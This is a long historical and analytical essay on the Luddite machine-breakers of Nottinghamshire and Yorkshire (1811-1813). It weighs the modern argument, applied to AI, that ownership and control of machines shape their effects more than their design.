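# The Luddites and the argument that control and ownership of technology matter more than the technology

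## What the Luddite argument says

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1817 in disputes over wages, prices and standards of work. They signed their letters in the name of Ned Ludd, an apprentice who, so the story went, smashed his knitting frame with a hammer when his master asked too much of him. Kevin Binfield, who edited an anthology of their writings, says in NPR's *Get with the times — here's what a 'Luddite' means today* that there is no evidence such a man existed. The government sent in the army and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and prosecutors described the accused as misguided vandals. Today "Luddite" commonly means a person who fears or dislikes technology. According to the journalist Brian Merchant, the modern insult began there, because business interests found it useful to name anyone who objected to a machine after a movement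 that had lost.

A growing number of writers think this view of the Luddites is backwards. They conclude from the Luddites' case that a machine's social effects depend more on who owns, directs and profits from it than on its technical properties. Advocates of this control argument now apply it above all to AI.

### Who makes the argument today

Merchant's book *Blood in the Machine* (2023), a sympathetic history of the rebellion, is the work that later writers draw on most. Karpf, in *We should all be Luddites now*, quotes its complaint that using "Luddite" as an insult implies "that to oppose technology is to oppose the future". In Current Affairs' *Why You Should Be a Luddite* (2024), Merchant defines Luddism as "questioning who machinery serves". Discussing the Industrial Revolution in *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment,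 a foreign-policy research institute, he says that the outcome comes down to how much democratic say workers have over the technology.

The novelist and digital-rights activist Cory Doctorow has turned this argument into a slogan, but its wording has changed. In *Science Fiction is a Luddite Literature*, Doctorow (2022) wrote that the Luddites asked "not merely what the technology does, but who it does it for". In *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI*, Doctorow (2026) called a machine's function "way less important" than whom it serves and whom it is used against. Hardly anyone would dispute the 2022 version, which gives some weight to both questions, but the 2026 version ranks them and could be wrong. The advertising copy for his new book, reproduced in Progressive Geographies' *Cory Doctorow, The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Life After AI* (2026), returns to the more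 modest claim.

In October 2025 the argument reached the Brookings Institution, a mainstream Washington research organisation. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) argues that the issue with AI goes beyond its capabilities to "who decides what those capabilities are used for, who benefits, and who pays". It criticises academics for treating technology as something that happens to firms, when owners of capital deploy it on purpose.

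The word "Luddite" became common in public debate in 2026. After Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centres, the *Washington Post* wrote that such a ban "would make the Luddites look good". Sanders replied that he was not a Luddite, and Nichols (2026), in *As AI Breathes Down Our Necks, It’s Time for a Luddite Renaissance*, told him that being one was nothing to be ashamed of. In May, Senator Chris Murphy urged graduating students to resist efficiency but assured them that he was not a Luddite either. Andi Zeisler, writing in the online magazine Salon, took this as proof of how well the old smear had worked. In *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back*, a podcast interview by Hayes (2026), the sociologist Alex Hanna calls AI "a cudgel against the working class". Northeastern Global News' *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intellgience?* (2026)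 recounts that the *Wall Street Journal* had by then declared a "Hot Luddite Summer".

The student Luddite clubs and New York's "Summer of Ludd" are largely about giving up smartphones and social media, which is closer to the popular meaning of "Luddite" than to a dispute over wages. Williams (2026) makes a purer argument about ownership, using astronomy as the example, in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*. Williams accepts that AI tools do useful things but objects that companies train models on a literature that scientists built and shared, and turn it into private wealth.

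### The vocabulary, in one bakery

The argument borrows its terms from law and economics, and a small bakery is enough to show what they mean.

Ownership is the legal right to a machine and to the income it earns. A woman who buys an oven for her bakery keeps the profit on the bread even while she is on holiday. Control is the power to decide whether, how and on what terms people use the machine. If a union contract forbids baking on Sundays, the union has some control over an oven it does not own, so an owner can share or lose control without selling anything. Bargaining power is workers' ability to obtain better terms, through scarce skills, organisation, law or other job options. The only person in town who can decorate a wedding cake has strong bargaining power. The labour share is the part of income paid to workers. If the bakery has £1,000 left after buying flour and fuel, and pays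 £600 of that in wages, the labour share is 60 percent and the remaining £400 goes to the owner of the capital.

The marginal product of labour is the extra output from one more worker or hour of work. Suppose four bakers make 400 loaves a night and a fifth brings the total to 480. The average is now 96 loaves each, but the marginal product is only 80, the number the fifth baker added. In a competitive labour market, wages tend towards the marginal product, because no owner wants to pay a baker more than he adds, and a rival bakery will outbid an owner who pays much less.

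Now the owner buys a kneading machine. Four bakers can make 600 loaves, and a fifth brings the total to 660. Average output per baker rises from 96 loaves to 132, while the marginal product falls from 80 to 60. If the price of bread doesn't change, the going wage falls by a quarter. Counting in loaves and ignoring ingredients, the labour share falls from about 83 percent to about 45. A wage always equals the labour share multiplied by output per worker, so a machine that raises output per worker can still lower the wage if it cuts the labour share by enough.

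### Three claims

The control argument bundles together three claims, and any one of them could be true while another is false.

1. Gains: who owns and directs a machine decides who gains from it.
2. Terms: employers and workers can use the same machine on better or worse terms for the workers.
3. Design: owners' interests influence which machines people invent and buy.

The claim about gains is nearly as old as the Luddites. Nichols quotes the co-operative writer William King, who reasoned in 1829 that a man whose machine produces as much as a thousand men "ought to enjoy the produce of a thousand men", but expected the machine to starve him instead. Doctorow argues in a 2022 essay that the new textile machines could have let the existing workforce make far more cloth in fewer hours for good pay, because larger sales would make up for lower prices. The owners chose instead, he says, to employ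 fewer people for the same long hours at lower rates, and kept the savings.

The argument's weak point is sales. If the price of cloth halves and customers buy only 50% more, revenue falls by a quarter. That leaves less money for wages no matter who owns the mill, because ownership doesn't change how strongly buyers respond to price. Some of the gain also goes to customers, not just to owners and workers. Doctorow grants that cheap cloth turned decent clothing from a luxury into something working people expected.

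*Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox* (Doctorow, 2025) uses two stories to illustrate the claim that the terms on which people use a technology matter. Doctorow calls a person assisted by a machine a "centaur" and a person who serves as a machine's assistant a "reverse centaur". He once ran a transcription model on his laptop to find a quotation in thirty hours of podcasts, checked the result against the recording, and was pleased. Another freelance writer put his name to nearly all of a 64-page newspaper supplement, work that teams of interns, editors and fact-checkers used to do. It included a summer reading list full of books that a chatbot had made up. Doctorow attributes the difference to who chose how to use the AI.

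The example is a good illustration of the argument but not a good test of it, because the two men used different tools for different jobs, and Doctorow says it is unclear whether anyone ordered the second writer to use AI. His earlier example of the computer-controlled milling machine is better because the machine is the same in both cases. It lets an employer replace a skilled machinist with a cheaper worker, which is deskilling, and it lets an amateur make precise parts she could not have made by hand.

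The claim about design concerns an earlier step, the choice of what to build. In *Cory Doctorow*, an interview with Lacy for the magazine *Red Pepper*, Doctorow said that automation tends to serve quality when labour leads it and quantity when capital does, because workers would spend the saved time on better work while bosses want their investment back. He also told Lacy that nothing in the tools themselves requires a particular use. These two statements are in tension. If owners get the machines that suit them, some machines will have the owners' purposes built in, and giving them to the workers may not help much. The Italian writer Eliana Como seems to recognise this. In *Technology creates monsters. The impact of artificial intelligence on work*, published by International Viewpoint in December 2026, she blames the economic and power system for AI's harms and also rejects the idea that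 technology is neutral. Strong evidence for the claim about design would therefore weaken the claim about terms, at least in its more optimistic versions.

### Two opposing views

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson call one rival to the Luddite argument the productivity bandwagon, the belief that higher productivity automatically raises wages. On this view, a better machine makes each worker more valuable, so firms compete to hire workers, which pushes up pay without anyone having to seize or regulate anything. A similar belief lies behind the remark by the investor and White House adviser David Friedberg, reported by NPR, that the fear of AI destroying jobs "is a Luddite idea that is being disproven every single day".

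Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, show that the belief has had eminent supporters and explain where it can fail. David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main work to say that his opinion had changed considerably. How far it changed is debatable, since Joel Mokyr and colleagues, whom Acemoglu and Johnson cite, think Ricardo still expected demand for labour to recover in the long run. The belief can fail at the step from productivity to the worker's value, as in the bakery. Some standard economic models rule this out by assuming that average and marginal product always rise in proportion. Automation, the use of machines for tasks that people did before, can stop them from doing so.

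Acemoglu and Johnson accept that machines do not always hurt workers. The automating industry may grow enough to hire more people for the tasks that remain, or its suppliers and customers may hire more. Better still, a technology may create new tasks that firms must hire people to do. Even then, they argue, workers who cannot vote or bargain collectively may see little of the gain. They only partly support Doctorow's argument, because they think power matters a great deal but that shared prosperity also requires the right kind of machine.

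The other rival view accepts that power matters but denies that it can do much about certain technologies. Jon Bateman, the host of the Carnegie podcast, told Merchant that he can imagine regulators keeping out Uber and protecting licensed taxi drivers, but finds it much harder to imagine a world in which people still made textiles at home. He suggested that some ways of producing things are so productive and so close to what consumers want that a society can soften their effects but cannot hold them back. The pressure to adopt them comes partly from customers, who like the cheap translation that translators fear, for example, and partly from rival firms and countries that adopt what others restrain.

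Merchant replied that there was a middle way, with machines in workshops under workers' control, a minimum wage, and a tax on machine-made cloth to support displaced workers. He conceded that this might not have yielded the same level of mass production. Asked for examples of it working, he said that industrial history "kind of goes one way", and pointed to the unionised car factories of the mid-twentieth century as a partial success. The concession seems important because, if a slower and fairer factory loses its customers to a faster one, the choice that Doctorow attributes to the owners was not entirely up to them.

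Some physical effects of a technology do not depend on who owns it. Coal dust damages miners' lungs whether a company, a state or the miners themselves own the pit. Control still affects how much dust people breathe, because whoever controls the pit can pay for ventilation.

### What would count as evidence

In the most useful cases, either the technology or control over it varies while the other stays the same. Different results from the same machine under different control support the argument, while the same results count against it. The three claims need somewhat different comparisons.

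| Claim | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | Owners or contracts differ, the machine does not, and the money goes to different people | Wages and profits move alike under private firms, states and cooperatives |
| Terms | Pay, hours and skill hold up better where workers have a say over the same machine | The work gets worse in the same way wherever the machine arrives |
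| Design | Buyers pass over a machine that performs as well because it leaves workers more control | The cheapest machine wins, whoever does the choosing |

Evidence that control matters is not enough to show that it matters more than technology. Wages, hours or safety would also have to differ more between workplaces that use the same machine under different control than between workplaces that use different machines under the same control. Few advocates of the control argument attempt this comparison.

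People who argue that new technology benefits workers usually mean that it does so *eventually*, and wages did eventually rise in the Industrial Revolution. Mokyr and colleagues note that, by many estimates, this took longer than an average working life. A study of a machine's effects over ten years can therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one that covers eighty.

The main difficulty is that machines and their owners tend to change together. Acemoglu and Johnson quote cotton spinners who complained to Parliament, in evidence that a committee reported in 1780, that the spinning jennies were "in the Hands of the Poor" and the newer patent machines mostly "in the Hands of the Rich". A jenny was small enough for a cottage, while its larger rival, the water-frame, stood in a factory. One historian wrote that the jenny multiplied human hands while the water-frame replaced human skill. A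 spinner who did badly out of the water-frame could not tell from her experience alone whether to blame the machine or its owner, since few spinners could have bought a factory and made the comparison. Acemoglu and Johnson also note that devices that make workers easier to monitor may move bargaining power from them to the firm. The owner then gains control because of what the machine does, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

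## Stocking frames in Nottinghamshire, 1811–1812

The first Luddites broke stocking frames, machines that knit a whole row of loops at once. William Lee invented the stocking frame in 1589, and it had changed little by 1811. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, knitters still powered it with their own muscles, mostly in their cottages and on frames they hired.

The knitters are very unlikely to have hated machinery itself, since they earned their living with it. Nottinghamshire is also about as favourable a case as possible for the control argument, because the stocking frame had stayed much the same while the terms on which people used it got worse.

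### How the trade worked

Hosiers, merchants who usually had their warehouses in Nottingham or Leicester, supplied stockings to the shops. They gave out yarn, often through middlemen known as bag hosiers, who took it round the villages and brought back the finished goods. The knitter worked the frame at home or in a small workshop while his wife and children wound yarn and sewed seams. The hosier paid by the item instead of by the hour, and the middleman kept the difference between what the hosier paid him and what he paid the knitter. *Rural Luddism and the makeshift economy of the Nottinghamshire framework knitters* (Roberts, 2017) cites an 1833 calculation by William Felkin, who later wrote the standard history of the trade, that half of the best stockings and two-thirds of the cheapest passed through middlemen.

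Few knitters owned the frame they worked on, because frames were complicated and expensive. *Engines of Mischief* (Randall, 2006) explains that most paid a weekly rent, which they owed whether or not they made any stockings. Suppose a knitter earns 12 shillings in a good week, owes 2 in rent and keeps 10. If the hosier gives him half as much work, he earns 6, still owes 2 and keeps 4, so a 50 percent cut in work reduces his income by 60 percent. The rent also gave frame owners a reason to spread the work thinly, since an owner with two frames and enough work for one could divide it and collect two rents.

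Besides hosiers, outsiders bought frames as an investment, and knitters accused these outsiders of being among the first to cut wages. Roberts notes that the knitters' own friendly societies, which were mutual insurance clubs, also invested their funds in frames. The clubs evidently still collected frame rent, since the workers' insurance lost value when hosiers agreed to lower rents.

The hosier's control had limits too. Randall points out that he could not set the pace of work in a cottage miles away or easily protect the frames he had placed there.

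### A knitter's week

Some employers paid partly in goods, a practice called truck. In February 1812 John Smith, the MP for Nottingham, told the Commons that these masters overcharged for linen, shoes and provisions, so that a man due 20 shillings a week probably got 5 shillings less, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Eleven days later he told the Commons that only the lesser masters did this. Edward Allen told a parliamentary committee that spring that hosiers got round the law against truck by raising frame rents and making the knitters buy from their warehouses, according to the summary by Luddite Bicentenary (2012). Another witness, Thomas Latham, complained that hosiers docked pay for faults the knitter could not prevent, according to Luddite Bicentenary's *14th May 1812* (2012).

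A weekly account has to combine figures from different years. Felkin put the average wage in the coarser branches, where about two-thirds of knitters worked, at around 7 shillings. A royal commission in 1844 found that frame rent, candles, oil and other expenses could take up to a third of a knitter's wage, according to Knitting Together's *The 1844 Royal Commission*. With 12 pence to the shilling, and with Smith's estimate of a quarter lost through truck, a bad week looks like this:

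| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Wage in the coarser branches | 7s 0d |
| Rent and expenses, at the worst rate of 1844 | −2s 4d |
| Left after expenses | 4s 8d |
| Loss if the employer pays in overpriced goods | −1s 2d |
| Real value of the week's pay | 3s 6d |

A quartern loaf, roughly four pounds of bread, then cost more than a shilling, so the family could buy about three.

This may be too gloomy, because Felkin's 7 shillings may already be what was left after expenses. An earlier parliamentary committee heard that knitters took home 6 or 8 shillings after deductions, according to Masonic Periodicals. Even then, the whole wage would have bought fewer than seven loaves. Other knitters earned far more, including Joseph Woolley, an unmarried knitter who left an autobiography and took no part in the riots. He earned nearly a pound a week in good times.

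### What the knitters complained of

Knitters' complaints about the wide frame set off the riots. On an ordinary frame, a knitter shaped the stocking as he worked, making what the trade called a full-fashioned stocking. A wide frame produced a flat sheet of knitted cloth, which workers cut into stocking shapes and sewed up. Knitters called these stockings "cut-ups" and considered them a fraud on the customer. They also believed that a charter from Charles II allowed only full-fashioned stockings and permitted knitters to destroy frames that made deceitful goods.

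People had long used wide frames without dispute to make pantaloons and other articles. In December 1811 the *Nottingham Review* wrote that the Luddites were breaking frames "not for being upon any new construction" but because of the poor goods made on them. The Duke of Newcastle, the Crown's representative in the county, thought the trouble came from a new machine that let manufacturers employ women in place of men. The two accounts can be reconciled because the wide frame was an old machine newly used for stockings. It took much less skill to operate, which opened the trade to cheaper workers.

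Robert Baker, a London magistrate whom the government had sent to Nottingham, wrote in February 1812 that hosiers who paid the higher prices were undersold in London. His letter is among the documents in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* A decent hosier could refuse to make cut-ups, but he would lose his customers. This is a small example of Bateman's point that owners do not choose freely.

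Knitters also objected to "colts", workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship required by law. They were defending a closed trade as well as a living wage, and the Luddites sometimes broke frames because women worked them. Knitters complained about rents too. Luddite Bicentenary reports that Thomas Large, another of the knitters' witnesses, asked Parliament to regulate rents and limit the number of frames for hire, though he accepted that this would leave fewer people in the trade.

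### War, closed markets and dear bread

None of these grievances was new in 1811, as Roberts points out, so they cannot explain why the frame-breaking began then. Randall's account of the slump explains most of the timing. From 1807 the British government's Orders in Council blockaded the ports that Napoleon controlled. The United States responded in 1809 by closing its ports to British ships. The harvests of 1810 and 1811 were poor, and food prices climbed.

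Richard Ryder, the Home Secretary, told the Commons that the hosiery trade had boomed about four years earlier, when South America opened to British goods, and that people outside the trade had then bought frames to rent out. Two years later the market failed, leaving too many frames and too many workers. Men were also switching from stockings and breeches to trousers, as the University of Nottingham notes. Baker reported that in many places a fifth of the knitters were out of work before the riots began, and that some hosiers took advantage by offering work at lower pay.

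Smith thought the decay of trade was the "real and primary cause" of the riots. If he was right, a slump would have hurt the knitters whoever owned the frames. Ownership still affected how the loss was shared, because knitters who rented their frames owed rent even when the work ran out.

Many knitters also had less to fall back on. Roberts estimates that landowners enclosed 84,475 acres of Nottinghamshire between 1787 and 1810, turning common land into private property. In Basford, one of the main Luddite villages, the inhabitants lost the use of nearly 1,500 acres where they could graze animals and gather firewood. A knitter with a cow and free fuel can refuse a low price for longer, so enclosure probably weakened the knitters' bargaining power before the slump.

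### From February 1811 to spring 1812

In the first protests, in February 1811, knitters entered workshops and pulled the jack wires out of wide frames, which stopped the machines without wrecking them (Binfield, 2004). The hosiers who made cut-ups would not give way. On 11 March village knitters gathered in Nottingham to put their case to their employers, and left quietly after the magistrates called out troops. That evening a crowd broke frames with hammers at Arnold, a village north of Nottingham. Randall, following the *Nottingham Journal*, puts the number of frames at 50, while Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2022) puts it at 63.

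After two more weeks of attacks, a meeting of hosiers recommended that the trade pay the "OLD PRICES" for all full-fashioned work. The summer was mostly quiet. The magistrates from London later suggested that this was also because the poor lived more easily in summer and the nights were too short for raiding.

In the autumn, trade worsened, the use of wide frames spread, and the raids resumed. On 10 November a party attacked a hosier's house at Bulwell, and the defenders shot and killed John Westby, a young widower with two small children. The others came back, broke into the house and smashed every wide frame, but left the ordinary ones alone. They also destroyed the furniture in revenge. Hosiers tried to cart their frames to safety in Nottingham, which left the people who had been renting them without work. A crowd stopped one cart and broke the frames on the roadside. Roberts counts 151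 Luddite incidents in the two main waves, from March to April 1811 and from October 1811 to February 1812, 124 of them in Nottinghamshire.

Between 14 November and 9 December the government sent 900 cavalry and 1,000 infantry to Nottingham, which Ryder called the largest force ever used against a local disturbance. Two more regiments followed in January. *The machine breakers* (Hobsbawm, 1952) gives a total of 12,000 troops for all the Luddite districts, more than Wellington took to fight in Spain and Portugal in 1808.

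Negotiations continued during the violence. In November some silk hosiers added sixpence a pair to the price of black stockings, and the knitters publicly thanked the firms that had signed. Randall takes the list of signatories as a sign that their frames were now safe. On 4 December the hosiers offered to consider the workmen's proposals if the violence stopped, and for a while it eased. But the hosiers who had agreed could not bind those who had not, and many ignored the new prices. The magistrates heard deputations from both sides and proposed a plan of conciliation. According to Russell, in *The Luddites*, the plan annoyed the hosiers so much that no magistrate tried again. The town corporation put £2,000 into a secret committee to catch the culprits, and a proclamation signed by Ned Ludd mocked it as the "Silly Committee".

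On 1 January 1812 the frame-breakers issued a declaration from "Ned Lud's Office, Sherwood Forest", which Marxists Internet Archive's *A Luddite Manifesto in Nottinghamshire, 1812* reprints. The writer declared the law against frame-breaking void, claiming that its promoters had obtained it by deceiving Parliament, and insisted that the royal charter was still in force. He threatened to destroy frames that made any of a list of "spurious articles", and frames whose workmen were paid less than the prices of 1809 or 1810 or were not paid in coin. These demands about products, rates and form of payment are roughly what a union contract covers.

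Frame-breaking already carried up to fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony when Ryder proposed the death penalty in Parliament on 14 February. Smith feared that it would make convictions harder to get. George Coldham, Nottingham's town clerk, reported that his informers would quit rather than help to hang a man. The bill became law on 20 March.

A less famous clause on rented machines, printed in UK Parliament's *The Frame Breaking Act*, required anyone holding another person's frame to tell the owner within 24 hours of learning that it was broken, and to go before a magistrate within 48. The clause makes sense if tenants had been helping the raiders, as Ryder suspected. Another member, quoted in Hansard's *Frame Work Bill*, wanted to make tenants liable for the frame's value so that they would have a reason to protect it.

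The Act was due to expire on 1 March 1814. It did not apply to the men tried in Nottingham in March 1812, because they had acted before it passed. The court transported two of them for fourteen years and three for seven. Their average age was eighteen. Ryder said that the raiders had by then broken nearly 1,000 frames, and Felkin later put the figure above 1,000, but Russell quotes a count of 624 at the end of February. By March the raids in Nottinghamshire had almost stopped.

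### Was it "collective bargaining by riot"?

Hobsbawm used the phrase "collective bargaining by riot" for machine-breaking meant to put pressure on employers, a practice he traced through a century of English disputes. He argued that some workers broke machines because the machines threatened their jobs, while others broke them because they were the employer's most exposed property. He placed the knitters of the East Midlands in the second group.

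Breaking frames suited the knitters' situation. A strike works only if enough people stay out, and the knitters were poor, had no strike fund and worked in cottages spread over dozens of villages. Nobody could work a broken frame at the lower rate. The hosier lost the frame as well as a week's stockings, and other hosiers had a reason to hesitate before cutting their rates.

Hobsbawm's best evidence is an 1814 letter from Nottingham's town clerk about a strike against the firm of J. and George Ray. Most of the men who worked for the Rays owned their frames, so they could hurt the firm simply by stopping work. Most other firms rented frames out, and the clerk wrote that they "through them acquire entire control of their workmen". He thought the knitters' most effective weapon against those firms had been to destroy the frames.

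This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in Nottinghamshire, with the same machine used in the same trade under two kinds of ownership. Rent would matter so much because a striker who rents still owes the money, and the hosier can give the frame to somebody else. But the letter is one official's opinion about how the men could fight, and it contains no evidence that knitters who owned their frames earned more for a pair of stockings.

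The choice of targets mostly fits Hobsbawm's account. Baker wrote that resentment against hosiers who paid under the price had been "the leading feature" throughout, and that the raiders had seldom touched other property. When one of them carried off some cloth at Clifton, it was returned the next day. Baker also mentioned attacks for which he could find no motive.

In January 1812 armed men in masks entered George Ball's house at Lenton, beat him and broke five stocking frames. Four belonged to Ball, a framework knitter who employed others, and one to the hosier Francis Braithwaite. A poster offering £200 for information stated that all five were working at the "FULL PRICE", and Ball's workmen signed a certificate stating that neither man had ever cut their pay.

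The poster is biased evidence, since Braithwaite was putting up £125 of the reward and the men who signed depended on Ball for work. Paying the full price would not rule out a quarrel over something else, such as colts. Still, Braithwaite evidently expected readers to be shocked by an attack on full-price frames, which suggests they knew such frames were usually spared and saw the attack as a breach of that rule.

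Roberts doubts the rule more generally. He finds that some raiders stole, some broke frames indiscriminately and some carried on during negotiations. He counts seventeen cases of arson between October and February and only fourteen threatening letters. The trade union campaign was weak in the villages where most of the raids took place. The knitters' 1812 petition to Parliament got 2,629 signatures in Nottingham and only 2,078 in the rest of the county, although about three-quarters of the frames were outside the town. Roberts concludes that the riots belong to an older tradition of rural protest that included poaching, burning ricks and rioting over food.

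Yet he also calls frame-breaking a rational response that brought many hosiers to terms, at least for a time. He seems to disagree with Hobsbawm mainly about organisation. A bargain needs someone on each side who can keep it, but the Luddite leaders could not always call off their followers, nor could the honourable hosiers discipline the rest. "Bargaining by riot" describes the pressure well, but it makes the negotiations sound more orderly than they were.

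Hobsbawm also goes too far when he writes that the East Midlands movement was not directed against new machinery "at all". The wide frame was the raiders' favourite target because it could make cut-ups more cheaply and with less skill than an ordinary frame could in the hands of an equally greedy hosier.

### What the knitters won, and for how long

The clearest gain was the return to the old prices in March 1811, which lasted until the autumn. The price increases of November and December broke down within weeks because too many hosiers ignored them. Derbyshire hosiers made concessions just over a week after the attacks began there, and Roberts thinks this kept the trouble close to the Nottinghamshire border.

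Gravener Henson, a Nottingham knitter, then led the knitters' campaign for a bill to regulate the trade. According to Luddite Bicentenary, the committee that examined the bill doubted the value of regulating frame rents but wanted them to be more transparent. The Commons weakened the bill, and the Lords rejected it in July 1812.

Binfield credits some concessions on wages with helping to end the riots, along with soldiers, spies, cheaper food and the withdrawal of the Orders in Council. With so many changes at once, nobody can tell how much frame-breaking contributed to any later improvement in pay. Any improvement did not last. In Leicester, according to British History Online's *The City of Leicester*, the rate for one type of stocking fell from 7s 6d a dozen in 1815 to 4s 6d in 1841, and another fell by more than half. Frame rent also survived. One estimate in 1843 held that a man could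 make 11 or 12 shillings a week on a wide frame, when a leading manufacturer had recently put average earnings at 6 or 7. Workers on the hated wide frames may by then have earned more than those on the older frames.

Owners could escape both machine-breaking and price lists by moving their business elsewhere. In about 1710 London journeymen broke around 100 frames in a dispute over apprentices, and the masters promised to obey the trade's rules. One master, Fellows, instead moved his frames to Nottingham, where he at one time had 49 apprentices, according to Felkin's account in History of Information's *William Felkin Reports that Luddism Began with the Destruction of Stocking Frames*. In 1816 the lace manufacturer John Heathcoat cut wages by a third at his Loughborough factory, and sixteen men broke in and destroyed more than fifty machines, according to Navickas in *Loughborough Luddism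 and the Pentrich Rising*. Heathcoat moved the business to Devon.

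## Shearing frames in Yorkshire, 1812–1813

In the West Riding of Yorkshire, the woollen district around Leeds and Huddersfield, the Luddites broke machines that took their work away altogether. The Nottinghamshire knitters, by contrast, earned their living on a machine and objected to how hosiers used it. Randall calls the Yorkshire conflict much more directly one of man against machine. The Yorkshire attacks are difficult to reconcile with the claim that the Luddites had nothing against machinery.

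### How croppers finished cloth

Woollen cloth comes off the loom with a rough surface. To finish it, a worker raised the loose surface fibres, called the nap, with the prickly heads of teasel plants, then cut them to an even length. Yorkshire people called the men who did this croppers. Their hand-held shears weighed forty or fifty pounds, according to *Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004). A careless stroke could spoil cloth that other people had already spun and woven, so employers had good reason to pay for skill.

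The gig mill raised the nap by running the cloth against a turning cylinder set with teasels. The shearing frame held the heavy shears and drew them across the cloth, so its operator needed much less skill and experience. Binfield notes that the frames could not match the finish of hand-cropped cloth, but hand-finishing cost far more.

A stocking knitter could ask his hosier for the old rate of pay and go on working the same frame, but a similar request would not have helped a cropper, because the owner of a shearing frame had bought it to employ fewer croppers.

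### The campaign in law

Yorkshire cloth workers petitioned against machines long before they began smashing them. In a 1786 petition, reprinted as UMass Dartmouth's *A Petition Against Machinery by Yorkshire Cloth Workers 1786* (2017), they complained that machines for preparing wool had put 4,000 men out of work. They raised the figure to 8,000 by counting one boy in each family who could no longer become an apprentice. They also said that the machines pulled out the wool and left the cloth threadbare. They asked anyone with the power to do so to prevent the machines' use, rather than asking the owners for better pay.

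The croppers had better legal grounds than most workers. A mid-sixteenth-century law from the reign of Edward VI prohibited gig mills, and the Statute of Artificers of 1563 required a seven-year apprenticeship to enter a trade. The croppers' union was among the strongest outside London. When shearmen in Wiltshire attacked gig mills and their owners' property in 1802, they and the Yorkshire croppers were swearing the same oath of loyalty.

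Large manufacturers responded by campaigning to repeal the old woollen statutes. Parliament held enquiries in 1803 and 1806. It suspended the statutes in 1803, renewed the suspension each year, and repealed them in 1809. *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* (Horn, 2005) records that Parliament also repealed the general apprenticeship law and ended magistrates' power to set wages in 1814.

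The old statutes had given the croppers some control over machines they did not own. When Parliament repealed them in 1809, it took that control away without changing who owned the machines. William Horsfall had put shearing frames in his mill at Marsden, near Huddersfield, in 1807, but Randall thinks other owners were slow to copy him partly because they feared retaliation. After 1809 William Cartwright and others installed the frames openly.

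### The attacks of early 1812

Trade was very bad by April 1812, when a meeting of merchants and manufacturers heard that cloth worth more than £1 million lay unsold in the county's warehouses. Small master dressers, who ran finishing workshops, could not match the prices of the mechanised mills, and Randall describes them as reluctantly buying shearing frames to survive. Many of the Luddites' first victims were therefore employers who would have preferred not to use the frames.

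On 22 February about a hundred men with blackened faces smashed frames in workshops at Marsh and Crosland Moor, near Huddersfield. Afterwards their leader called the roll, and each man answered to a number. In March a party broke tools at Samuel Swallow's house, asked him for arms and wished him goodnight. James Brook of Honley had taken his new frame apart because he feared a raid. Raiders smashed the parts but left all his other shears undamaged. In Leeds, raiders cut up eighteen pieces of fine cloth that a firm had dressed by machine.

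This worked against the small masters, most of whom had taken down their frames or lost them by early April. But the big mills were still running theirs, and as long as they did, a small master who went back to hand shears would lose his customers. The croppers could therefore win only by stopping nearly every frame in the district.

The Luddites turned to the mills. Magistrates had advised owners to dismantle their frames, but Joseph Foster of Horbury refused, according to Navickas in *Luddism, Incendiarism, and the Defence of Rural 'Task-scapes' in 1812*. On 9 April a crowd of perhaps 300 wrecked his frames and cloth, and set fire to his bookkeeper's house after treating the family violently.

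Cartwright was better prepared at Rawfolds Mill, near Heckmondwike. History Today's *Yorkshire's Luddites* recounts that he had slept there for six weeks and had five soldiers, four of his own workers, spiked rollers and a supply of acid to pour on intruders. Between 130 and 150 men reached the mill soon after midnight on 12 April. They attacked the door with axes and broke almost 300 windows, while the defenders fired about 140 rounds in twenty minutes. The attackers never got in, and two of them, John Booth and Samuel Hartley, died of their wounds.

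Six days later somebody shot at Cartwright on the road and missed. On 28 April four men ambushed Horsfall as he rode home from Huddersfield market, and he died of his wounds. Horsfall had placed cannon at his mill and had reportedly boasted that he would ride up to his saddle girths in Luddite blood.

### Trials, hangings and the end of the movement

After the murder, Luddites in Yorkshire mostly raided houses for guns. Earl Fitzwilliam, the Crown's representative in the West Riding, tried to explain this in a July letter to the Home Secretary, published as *Report of Luddite activity in Yorkshire, 1812*. He thought the men had first combined to destroy machinery, then threatened its owners as another way of getting rid of it. He found no evidence for the rumours of military drilling, which he called "the offspring of fear".

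In an account reprinted in Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*, an informer in Barnsley claimed that 8,000 men around Sheffield were nearly ready with arms and that the Luddites meant to overthrow the government. He was repeating what other people had told him, and the committee men he named were weavers, not croppers. Randall finds that radicals did join as the movement spread beyond the trade, and that this let spies in. The croppers themselves were hard to infiltrate because a stranger had to prove he could finish cloth. General Maitland, who commanded the troops in the North, tried and failed to recruit shearmen from the West Country as spies.

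The army had nearly 2,000 regular soldiers in Yorkshire, along with perhaps 12,000 militia. Joseph Radcliffe, a Huddersfield magistrate, interrogated suspects harshly, and Randall thinks he probably used torture. The authorities were able to make their case against Horsfall's killers when one of them, Benjamin Walker, testified in return for his freedom. A special court at York tried George Mellor, William Thorpe and Thomas Smith on 6 January 1813. The jury convicted them in twenty minutes, and they were executed within 36 hours of being sentenced.

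The next day, eight men stood trial for attacking Rawfolds Mill. All were croppers aged between 22 and 32, according to Luddite Bicentenary's *The trial of the men accused of attacking Rawfolds Mill* (2013). They were charged with beginning to demolish a mill because the new death penalty for frame-breaking applied only to the knitting trade. History Today reports that the jury convicted all eight, but a Victorian account on Dickens Journals Online lists five convictions and three acquittals, with names. The five were hanged on 16 January with nine others.

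The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* puts the total hanged at York at seventeen. Three were hanged for murder, five for the attack on Rawfolds, and the other nine mostly for burglary and robbery, including thefts of arms. One group of defendants had stolen banknotes, 12 shillings in silver and some butter.

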